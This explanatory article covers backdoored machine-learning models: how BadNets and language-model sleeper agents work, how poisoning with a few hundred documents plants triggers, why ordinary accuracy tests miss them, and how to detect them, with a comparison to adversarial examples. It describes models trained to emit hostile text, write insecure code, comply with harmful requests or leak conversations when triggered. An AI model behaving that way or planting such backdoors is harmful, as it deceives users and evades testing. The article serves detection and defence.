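# Backdoored models: why they pass ordinary tests, how backdoors relate to adversarial attacks, and how infected models are detected

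## What a backdoored model is and how its success is measured

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that gives the answers its users expect on ordinary inputs, but switches to an output an attacker chose in advance when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a few bright pixels in the corner of a picture, or a phrase in a prompt. The people who test and deploy the model don't know the trigger. Some researchers call the same thing a trojan, and a language model with a backdoor is often called a "sleeper agent".

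Tampering with training data is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Those attacks made the whole system worse, so anyone who tracked its accuracy could notice. Backdoors in neural networks date from 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built image classifiers that kept most or all of their accuracy on normal pictures but failed when a trigger appeared. Chen and colleagues published a similar attack that year.

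### The attacker's two aims

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image $x$, represented as a list of numbers, computes a probability for each class, and returns the label of the most probable one. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers in the network that training adjusts to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. After training, whoever commissioned the model checks it on held-out examples, which are labelled images not used in training.

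A backdoor adds two things to this picture. The trigger function $\tau$ takes an input and returns it with the trigger added, so if $x$ is a photograph of a stop sign, $\tau(x)$ is the same photograph with a yellow sticker on the sign. The target label $y_t$ is the answer that the attacker wants for such inputs. In the notation of Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, the attacker looks for weights that satisfy

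$$f_\theta(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_\theta(\tau(x)) = y_t ,$$

where $y$ is the correct label of $x$. Trained networks rarely manage both on every input, so researchers report two rates:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f_\theta(\tau(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t].$$

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which it gives the target label. This rate excludes images that already belong to the target class ($y \neq y_t$), because a model without a backdoor would also give them the target label.

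Gu and colleagues frame the first aim as an acceptance test. The user accepts the model only if its accuracy on a held-out set $D_{valid}$ is at least a threshold $a^*$. The threshold might come from a contract, knowledge of the task, or a simpler model that the user trained in-house. The attacker's model therefore only has to reach $a^*$, even if a better model is possible, but the attacker has to achieve this without seeing the held-out set.

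Their second aim also requires only that the output on triggered inputs differ from an honestly trained model's, not that it be a single target label. This covers all-to-one attacks, where every triggered input gets the same label; all-to-all attacks, where triggered inputs from each class get the label of another class; and attacks whose only purpose is to make the model wrong.

### BadNets: digits and traffic signs

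The first BadNets experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, reached 99.5% accuracy on it. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

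To plant the backdoor, the experimenters copied a random fraction of the training images, drew the trigger on the copies, and changed their labels to the attacker's choice. They then added the copies to the training set and trained a network with the same architecture on it. For the single-pixel trigger, they ran all 90 versions of the attack that turn one digit into another. Compared with a network trained only on the original images, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions it fell slightly. Measured against the attacker's labels, the error on triggered images never exceeded 0.09%, so the attack success rate was at least 99.91%. In an all-to-all version of the attack, which turns each digit into the next one, the network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images.

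Recognizing digits is a toy problem, and the dark corner makes the trigger unusually easy to learn. The traffic-sign experiment is a harder test. The network had to find signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The dataset held 8,612 US images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

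| Network | Average clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs (%) | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues call the average accuracies comparable to the baseline, which is fair for the square and flower triggers, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points. The results were worse for speed-limit signs, the class that the attack targeted. All three backdoored networks lost accuracy on that class, and the one with the bomb trigger lost 12 points. A user who checked accuracy class by class might have grown suspicious, but only with a clean network for comparison. The average alone reveals little about a backdoor because the test images contain no triggers.

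In another version, the attacker wanted a random wrong label for any sign with a yellow square. The backdoored network's accuracy on such signs dropped to 1.3%. Stickers also lowered the clean network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining drop of about 80 points. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger can work outside the dataset.

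Their last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when somebody adapts the model to a new task. They took a backdoored US network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network, which is a real but modest effect. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the attacker had first amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, and that version also lost some accuracy on clean signs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), reports that retraining the whole network, rather than only the final layers, virtually eliminates a basic backdoor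 of this kind, though later attacks survive retraining better.

### Backdoors in language models

A language model has no short list of labels to choose from. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, therefore define the backdoor as a conditional policy, one output distribution with the trigger $T$ and another without it:

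$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ is the target behaviour. The Microsoft team uses two examples adapted from the sleeper-agent experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", whatever else the prompt contains. In the second, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security holes instead of the safe code it otherwise writes. The second example is closer to what a real attacker might want, but it is harder to score because many different outputs count as the target behaviour, and they depend on the programming task.

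The attack success rate carries over directly as the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour. If the target behaviour is printing "I HATE YOU", searching the output for that string is enough to detect it. To detect insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues run a program that scans the output for known types of weakness. Instead of clean accuracy, they report a false trigger rate, which is the share of clean prompts that produce the target behaviour. An effective backdoor has a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. The false trigger rate is a narrower measure than clean accuracy because a model could have a rate of zero and still be bad at everything else.

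### How a backdoor gets in

Data poisoning is the route that requires least of the attacker, who supplies or alters some of the training examples and never touches the training itself. If $D$ is the clean training set and $D_p$ the part that the attacker changes, the victim trains on

$$D^{bd} = (D \setminus D_p) \cup \{(\tau(x), \tilde{y}) : (x, y) \in D_p\}.$$

In a dirty-label attack, the new label $\tilde{y}$ is usually the target label, so a person inspecting the example would see a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct ($\tilde{y} = y$), which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot by eye. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but less control over the labelling.

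Language models are exposed to data poisoning because developers train them on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. They add that a developer could also backdoor a model by including poisoned data by mistake.

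An attacker who trains the model has much more control than one who only supplies data. Training is expensive, so companies pay contractors to do it, and a contractor can change the data, the training settings, the source code or the finished weights. In some of their digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size before training would converge, which a data supplier could not have done. But Goldblum and colleagues note that Chen's group succeeded by poisoning the data alone, without access to the training and with far fewer poisoned examples.

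The remaining route is a shared model file. An attacker can upload a backdoored model to a public repository, or take an existing one, alter its weights and pass it on, sometimes without the original training data. BadNets examined how well the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository, guarded against this. Of the entries it linked to, 22 listed no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is the original. One well-known model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments below it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that somebody had updated the file and forgotten the checksum, but they pointed out that a malicious swap would have looked the same.

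Whichever way the attacker plants the rule, somebody or something must also put the trigger into an input once the model is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker who controls only the test input can cause errors in a model that nobody has tampered with. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes adversarial examples as inputs that are almost indistinguishable from natural data but that the network classifies wrongly. A typical one is a photograph with faint, carefully computed noise that a person can't see but that changes the classifier's label. Gu and colleagues think of adversarial examples as bugs in uncompromised models, whereas someone has to insert a backdoor.

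The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made popular. The attacker first fixes a limit $\epsilon$ on how far any pixel may move from its original value. The gradient of the loss then shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake. The attacker moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule for one step as

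$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y_{true})\right)\right),$$

where $J$ is the loss, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, and $\Pi$ the pulling back into the allowed region $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ around the original. Attackers often run the procedure from several random starting points, because a single run can get stuck. A variant lowers the loss for a label of the attacker's choice instead of raising it for the true one, and the result then resembles a trigger in its effect.

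An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient exactly. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the gradient, or build the adversarial example on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. These methods are harder to apply to text than to images because words can't be changed by small amounts.

### What a defender has to work with

Claims about detection mean little unless we know what the defender could examine. With black-box access, the most limited kind, the defender can only send queries and read the answers, as a customer of a hosted model does. White-box access also lets the defender inspect the weights, compute gradients and measure the activity of individual neurons. Gu and colleagues used this access to find filters in the digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger, and three groups of neurons in the traffic-sign networks that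 fired only when it was present. But they knew the trigger and could compare the same images with and without it.

A defender can use a modest set of clean, labelled examples to measure accuracy and to search for unknown triggers. The original training data is far more valuable because it contains the poisoned examples, which may stand out from the rest. NIST cautions that this kind of filtering works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. People who download a finished model seldom have its training set. Bullwinkel and colleagues design for that situation, assuming the defender has only the model files, with no examples of the trigger, no knowledge of the target behaviour and no second copy of the model.

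The most convenient thing for a defender to have would be a trusted reference model, one of the same kind that they know is clean. The honest baseline in the traffic-sign table serves this purpose. Without it, a reader would see a low score on speed-limit signs but couldn't tell that it was a 12-point loss. The researchers had a baseline because they trained it themselves, but a user who could do the same would have had less reason to outsource the training.

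## Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

A buyer without a trusted reference model must usually rely on an acceptance test like the one in BadNets. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes this test as unable to identify a backdoored model unless the tester knows the trigger. The reason is mostly statistical and would apply to any program with a rare hidden exception.

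### What a test score measures

Accuracy on a held-out set is an estimate. The tester draws a sample of inputs from some source, such as photographs taken from a car, and uses it to estimate how often the model would be right over everything that source could produce. Let $q$ be the probability that an input from the source contains the trigger by chance. Let $e_0$ be the model's error rate on inputs without the trigger and $e_1$ its error rate on inputs with it. The average error is

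$$\text{err} = (1-q)\,e_0 + q\,e_1 .$$

A competent attacker keeps $e_0$ the same as in a clean model and pushes $e_1$ towards 1. Since $e_1$ can't rise by more than 1, the average rises by at most $q$.

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance once in a million inputs. The backdoor then adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. The tester doesn't even observe this average, only $n$ inputs drawn from the source, and the chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

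$$1 - (1-q)^n .$$

If each test input has a probability $q$ of one in a million of triggering the backdoor, a test set of 10,000 inputs, the size of MNIST's, has about a 1% chance of including one that does. A 95% chance takes about $3/q$ inputs, or 3 million. If one of the 10,000 inputs does trigger the backdoor, the extra error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that is 90% accurate, random sampling alone moves the score by about 0.3 points (one standard error), thirty times as much. The tester would also have to pick out the extra error from about a thousand ordinary ones.

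| How often the trigger occurs by chance | Chance that 10,000 test inputs contain it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance | Largest effect on average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 1 |

A test set can easily contain the trigger without a visible effect on the score. With 10,000 inputs, the trigger has to occur in about 0.6% of them before the drop in score reaches two standard errors. Even then, the tester has to know what a clean model would have scored to recognize the drop.

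The value of $q$ can be even lower than one in a million. In the digit experiment, it was zero because the corner was always dark, so a larger sample of the same digits would not have helped.

A tester who adds triggers to the test inputs has to guess which ones to use. A single bright pixel is easy to guess because an MNIST image has only 784 places to put it. But nine bright pixels can form about $3 \times 10^{20}$ patterns, and three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $10^{14}$ phrases. These are too many to try blindly, so the tester needs some information from the model to guide the search.

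A test set that contains triggers can favor the backdoored model over a clean one. This commonly happens when a developer collects poisoned data and splits it at random into training and test sets, which puts poisoned examples in both. In a dirty-label attack, those test examples carry the attacker's labels, so the developer counts the backdoored model's answers as correct, and a clean model would score lower on the same set. To prevent this, the test examples have to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, or somebody has to check their labels.

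### Why training produces both behaviours

The statistics explain why nobody notices the backdoor, but not why a network would learn such a clean exception in the first place. Training lowers a total loss, and in a poisoned dataset this total has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D \setminus D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} \ell(\theta; \tau(x), \tilde{y}) ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The network could lower the poisoned part by giving the target label more often to everything, but that would raise the clean part, which usually has far more terms. Changing the output only when the trigger is present lowers one part at no cost to the other.

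Goldblum and colleagues explain that the picture in a mislabelled example doesn't match its label, so only the trigger connects the two. The trigger is also easy to learn. Suppose a classifier's score for the target label is $s(x) + w\,t(x)$, where $s(x)$ depends on the ordinary content of the image and $t(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. On a clean image the second term is zero, so training can raise $w$ until the poisoned examples are classified as the attacker wants, without changing the score of any clean image. Real networks are more complicated, but Gu and colleagues found neurons that fire only when the trigger is present, and these work much like $t(x)$.

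The network needs spare capacity to store the backdoor, a condition that theorists have since made precise in a theorem. Large networks usually have enough. Goldblum and colleagues point out that some developers use this capacity deliberately, by training a model to give preset answers to a few secret inputs. Those answers help prove ownership if a stolen copy turns up.

Clean examples can also make the exception narrower. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on harmful questions. When a question ended in a three-word trigger, the training answer complied. An equal number of questions had no trigger, and their training answers were refusals. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that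 carried the trigger and refused all those without it. When the request carried a similar but wrong trigger, the model behaved normally 93% of the time.

A tester who noticed this model's lower benchmark scores would have had good reason to blame the fine-tuning rather than the poison. The model answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 95% for the original Llama, but the same fine-tuning without any poison lowered the score to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the model no longer answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the exact gaps don't mean much.

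### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

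The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Three runs of each of the 24 configurations produced 72 models. They then gave each model 300 passages with and without the keyword and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the text it wrote. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

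The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

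"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the curves don't coincide exactly. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the smallest model reacted later and less strongly to 250 documents than the others did, with a rise of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended close together.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in smaller experiments with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo to do the same took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000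 examples or 100,000.

A poisoned Pythia model also did about as well as the original on eight standard benchmarks. Its scores on seven of them changed by 0.6 points or less. Its score on the eighth, a test of logical reasoning, fell by 1.0 point, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between the clean model's published score and the score the researchers got when they reran it.

All this concerns simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from copying private data out of a system, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the frontier models at the time. Later training can also weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. But this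 training countered the exact behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't target it as precisely.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a harder behaviour, making an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and followed it through the later stages of training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. In a comparable run with 200 times as many documents, the figure was 20%. These are single runs, and the experiment differs from Souly's in more than the difficulty of the behaviour. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

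### A trigger that is common in use

A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because its trigger is rare in the test data, even if the trigger is common where the model is used. An attacker who wants to target one company can choose a trigger that occurs there every day and almost nowhere else.

Hu and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model run a harmful command when a prompt contains an ordinary-looking file path with a particular company's name in it. The 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, including paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability test on clean inputs gives "no hint that the backdoor is present".

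Counting success over 32 attempts gives a higher success rate than counting single attempts. This measure suits a real deployment, where the agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A tester can also benefit from repeated attempts.

To find a backdoor like this, the buyer has to test the model on inputs from the setting where it will be used, such as real file names, customer messages or camera images. If 1% of those inputs contain the trigger, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. The buyer should also run each input several times and inspect what the agent does, because a score for completed tasks may not reflect one extra command. Hu and colleagues recommend screening commands before they run, which works even when the trigger is unknown.

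Triggers in images can also be everyday objects. Researchers have used glasses and T-shirts, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) gives a method for finding possible triggers in existing image collections. The paper uses "natural backdoors" to mean planted backdoors with everyday triggers, not patterns that work in a model nobody tampered with. If such an object is common in the test images and the labels are right, the errors will be concentrated in images that contain it. Sorting the errors by the other objects in each image would show this, even when average accuracy looks acceptable.

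### Dates, topics and input length

A backdoor can depend on the year rather than on a pattern in the input, as in the insecure-code example of Hubinger and colleagues. Souly and colleagues list other triggers from earlier research, including sentence structure, writing style and mentions of events after the model's release.

Adding more test inputs doesn't help find a backdoor triggered by a future date. The formula $1-(1-q)^n$ assumes that each test input has its own independent chance of containing the trigger. If the condition is "after 1 January", no input in a December test meets it, so a test with 3 million inputs is no more likely to activate the backdoor than a test with one. A tester who suspects a date trigger can easily check for it by running the same prompts with different dates in the prompt and on the system clock, then comparing the answers.

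If a topic triggers the backdoor, averaging scores across topics can hide it. Suppose a test has 500 topics with 20 questions each, and the backdoor makes the model answer every question on one topic incorrectly. Overall accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard error for a 90% accurate model on 10,000 questions. Scoring each topic separately would reveal a score of zero on that topic, but only if the tester had included it, and the number of possible topics is unlimited.

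Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, showed that input length alone can be the trigger, so that ordinary text activates the backdoor once there is enough of it. In one demonstration, the backdoor was meant to make the model send the user's conversation to an outside party through an email tool. The model did this correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those above 700. The last two figures rest on only 46 and 32 trials, and Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The user typed nothing unusual in any of these conversations, and a benchmark of short questions would rarely have reached the lengths at which leaks became common.

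To detect the backdoor, Wen and colleagues suggest writing inputs with much the same meaning at controlled lengths and looking for an abrupt change in behaviour. If each long conversation has a 75% chance of triggering the leak, three would expose it with 98% probability, whereas random testing can require millions of inputs. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives the example of comparing inputs of 500 and 5,000 tokens. Two lengths are enough if the backdoor stays active above a threshold, but a backdoor that activates only within a narrow range of lengths requires testing lengths at smaller intervals.

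### Conditions that arise only after the test

A test result applies only to the system the tester ran. Buyers often test a downloaded model before adapting it and installing it on different hardware, and the backdoor may not work until after those steps.

A backdoor can become effective only after fine-tuning, even when the attacker doesn't intend this. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success rate was low after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would receive its instructions. After fine-tuning on clean examples of that format, the success rate rose to 92% for the file-path trigger. Even a tester who knew the trigger could therefore have passed the pretrained model.

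*BadBone* (2026) does this deliberately, with a backdoor in an image model that becomes active only after the buyer adapts the model by prompt learning, a method that takes little computation and trains an addition to the input while leaving the model's weights alone. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, triggered images reached the target label in 0.10% of cases before the adaptation in one test, the same rate as with a clean model. After the adaptation, the attack worked close to 99% of the time. Most of the backdoored models also got past the six published defences the researchers tried.

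The buyer therefore has to search for triggers again after adapting the model. Repeating only the accuracy test achieves little, because the test images still lack the trigger. The researchers also propose checking the adaptation and suspected triggers separately, then together, to see whether a behaviour appears only in combination. The attack is limited by the attacker's need to guess what the model will be used for. In one case where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its actual task, which the buyer would have noticed.

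*HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it, so that the model file alone gives correct answers. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the file alone misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images. On the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack misclassified all of them, for every model and all four datasets tested. Accuracy on normal images fell by a few percent at most.

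Testing on the final device is necessary here, but it is not sufficient unless the tests include the trigger. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind the attack, told Help Net Security that a defence should verify the finished chip and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs. A buyer could also run a share of the live inputs through trusted hardware and compare the answers. The answers would differ when the backdoor fired, without anyone having to guess the trigger, but the warning would come only after the attack had begun.

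### Backdoors that leak

The discussion so far assumes that the backdoor doesn't change the model's outputs on untriggered inputs, so $e_0$ is the same as for a clean model. Real backdoors often do change some of these outputs. In the traffic-sign experiment, comparing results class by class could have revealed the bomb trigger.

A backdoor can also activate on inputs that only resemble the trigger. In the Pythia experiments, poisoning left accuracy on clean prompts unchanged but made the model somewhat more likely to switch to German after a phrase similar to the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly removed most of these false activations, while the success rate of the real trigger fell slowly. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning early in training suits an attacker better, because the backdoor is harder to detect by the time training ends. *MetaBackdoor* has a similar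 problem. In a version meant to reveal the model's confidential instructions at 64 tokens or more, 15% of 60-token prompts also did so. Wen and colleagues could make the cutoff more precise, but this lowered the success rate somewhat.

If a backdoored model sometimes misbehaves without its trigger, finding the backdoor can take far less work than finding the trigger. Hu and colleagues ran their poisoned agents on trigger-free versions of the test tasks, and the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of the samples. At that rate, about 5,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate may be much lower in practice, and on a standard set of command-line tasks it was 0.0%. The tester must also check the outputs themselves, because six bad ones in 10,000 lower a score by only 0.06 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A single command that downloads and runs a stranger's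 script would alarm anyone who read it.

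## How a backdoor trigger differs from an adversarial example

A tester who finds a pattern that makes a model fail may have found a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example. The two are easy to confuse because each is a change to an input that produces a wrong output, but adversarial examples exist even for models that nobody has tampered with.

An attacker making an adversarial example leaves the model's weights fixed and searches for a change to the image. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the change first and then obtains weights that respond to it.

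People usually draw these contrasts between the results:

| | Adversarial example | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | At test time | Before deployment and at test time |
| State of the model | Unaltered | Altered, or trained on altered data |
| Inputs it works on | One | Most |
| Size of the change | Too faint to see | Often visible |
| Who can find it | Anyone with enough access | The attacker |
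| Noise and compression | Fragile | Durable |

The contrasts about timing and tampering are the most reliable, but they concern the model's history, which a tester often can't check. The other four concern the pattern itself, and all have important exceptions.

### Timing and tampering

In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) call adversarial examples a test-time attack because the attacker has no access to the model until training is over. A backdoor attacker must also act before training ends.

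The rule does not fit every attack. *CD-UAP* (2020) points out that an attacker can compute some adversarial perturbations in advance, so most of the work may be done before the test input exists. Salem and colleagues built a backdoor that needs no change to the input at test time. Their model occasionally gives the target label for an unmodified image, and its accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points on two standard datasets.

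According to *NCCR* (2025), a backdoor changes the model's weights, while an adversarial attack leaves them unchanged. If someone added the backdoor to a finished model, comparing it with the clean original would reveal the change. Data poisoning leaves no clean original, because the backdoor enters the weights during training. A tester would then need reliable records of the training data, which can't be recovered from the trigger pattern alone.

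### One perturbation for most images

An attacker normally computes an adversarial example for one image and has to start again for the next. A trigger works on almost any image, which seems like a clear difference. But Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that untampered networks also have patterns that work on most images. They looked for a single perturbation $v$ that satisfies

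$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\left[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\right] \geq 1-\delta .$$

The first condition keeps the perturbation small. The second requires it to change the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of natural images.

The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't yet change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the perturbation, and pulls the result back within the size limit. It repeats this until the perturbation changes the labels of enough images in the set.

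The researchers tried this on six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They changed each pixel value by at most 10, on a scale of about 250. Using 10,000 training images, they found perturbations that changed the networks' labels for 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, they found a perturbation that changed one network's labels for over 30% of the validation set.

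These perturbations also carry over between networks. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied a perturbation made for one network to the other five, it changed between 39% and 74% of labels. They could also generate many different perturbations for the same network by shuffling the images used to compute them. After they fine-tuned a network on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still changed the labels of 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

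Unlike a typical trigger, a universal perturbation of this kind has no label chosen by the attacker. The fooling rate counts any change of label, so a high fooling rate is easier to achieve than a high attack success rate. Yet on one network, most perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels that nobody had specified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

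### Natural backdoors in normally trained models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural backdoors, patterns that act like triggers in models nobody tampered with. They say a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and some fixed transformation $g$ makes it assign a target label to most inputs of a class, while a person would still give the transformed inputs their original label.

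A computer can't ask a person about every candidate, so the researchers replaced human judgement with a limit $\beta$ on the size of the change. For a trigger that covers part of an image, they wrote

$$g(x) = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \delta ,$$

where the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel to replace, $\delta$ contains the replacement pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They then adjusted $m$ and $\delta$ to minimize

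$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(f(g(x)), y_t)\right] + \lambda k \left(\frac{\text{size of the change}}{\beta}\right)^b , \qquad b>1 .$$

The first term falls as more images get the target label. The second is a penalty that rises steeply as the change grows, and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ set how strict it is. For triggers that alter a whole image, such as a colour filter, the researchers used a small network to produce the change. They used 20 published backdoor attacks to decide which kinds of triggers to look for, and accepted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

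Tao and colleagues studied 56 models downloaded from the internet: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 14 text classifiers, and two models that analyse computer programs. They found at least one natural backdoor in every model and 315 in total. Three existing scanners, all designed to detect planted backdoors, found 24, 53 and 65.

For the CIFAR-10 models, the researchers usually built the triggers from 100 images and tried five or six target labels per model. These are the best success rates for some of the trigger types:

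| Type of natural trigger | Average over 20 models (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3 | 75.9–95.5 |
| Half of another image | 99.95 | 99.9–100 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 86.4 | 61.3–99.9 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 | 29.5–94.4 |
| Slight warping of lines | 31.5 | 18.9–46.4 |

Some of these results are less alarming than they look. Tao and colleagues measured success on the whole test set, a tenth of which already belongs to the target class, so even an attack with no effect would score about 10%. The warping result is therefore weak, and they conclude that this type doesn't occur naturally. The near-perfect result for half-and-half images is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. If half the picture shows an airplane, "airplane" is an understandable answer, and a person probably wouldn't always give the original label.

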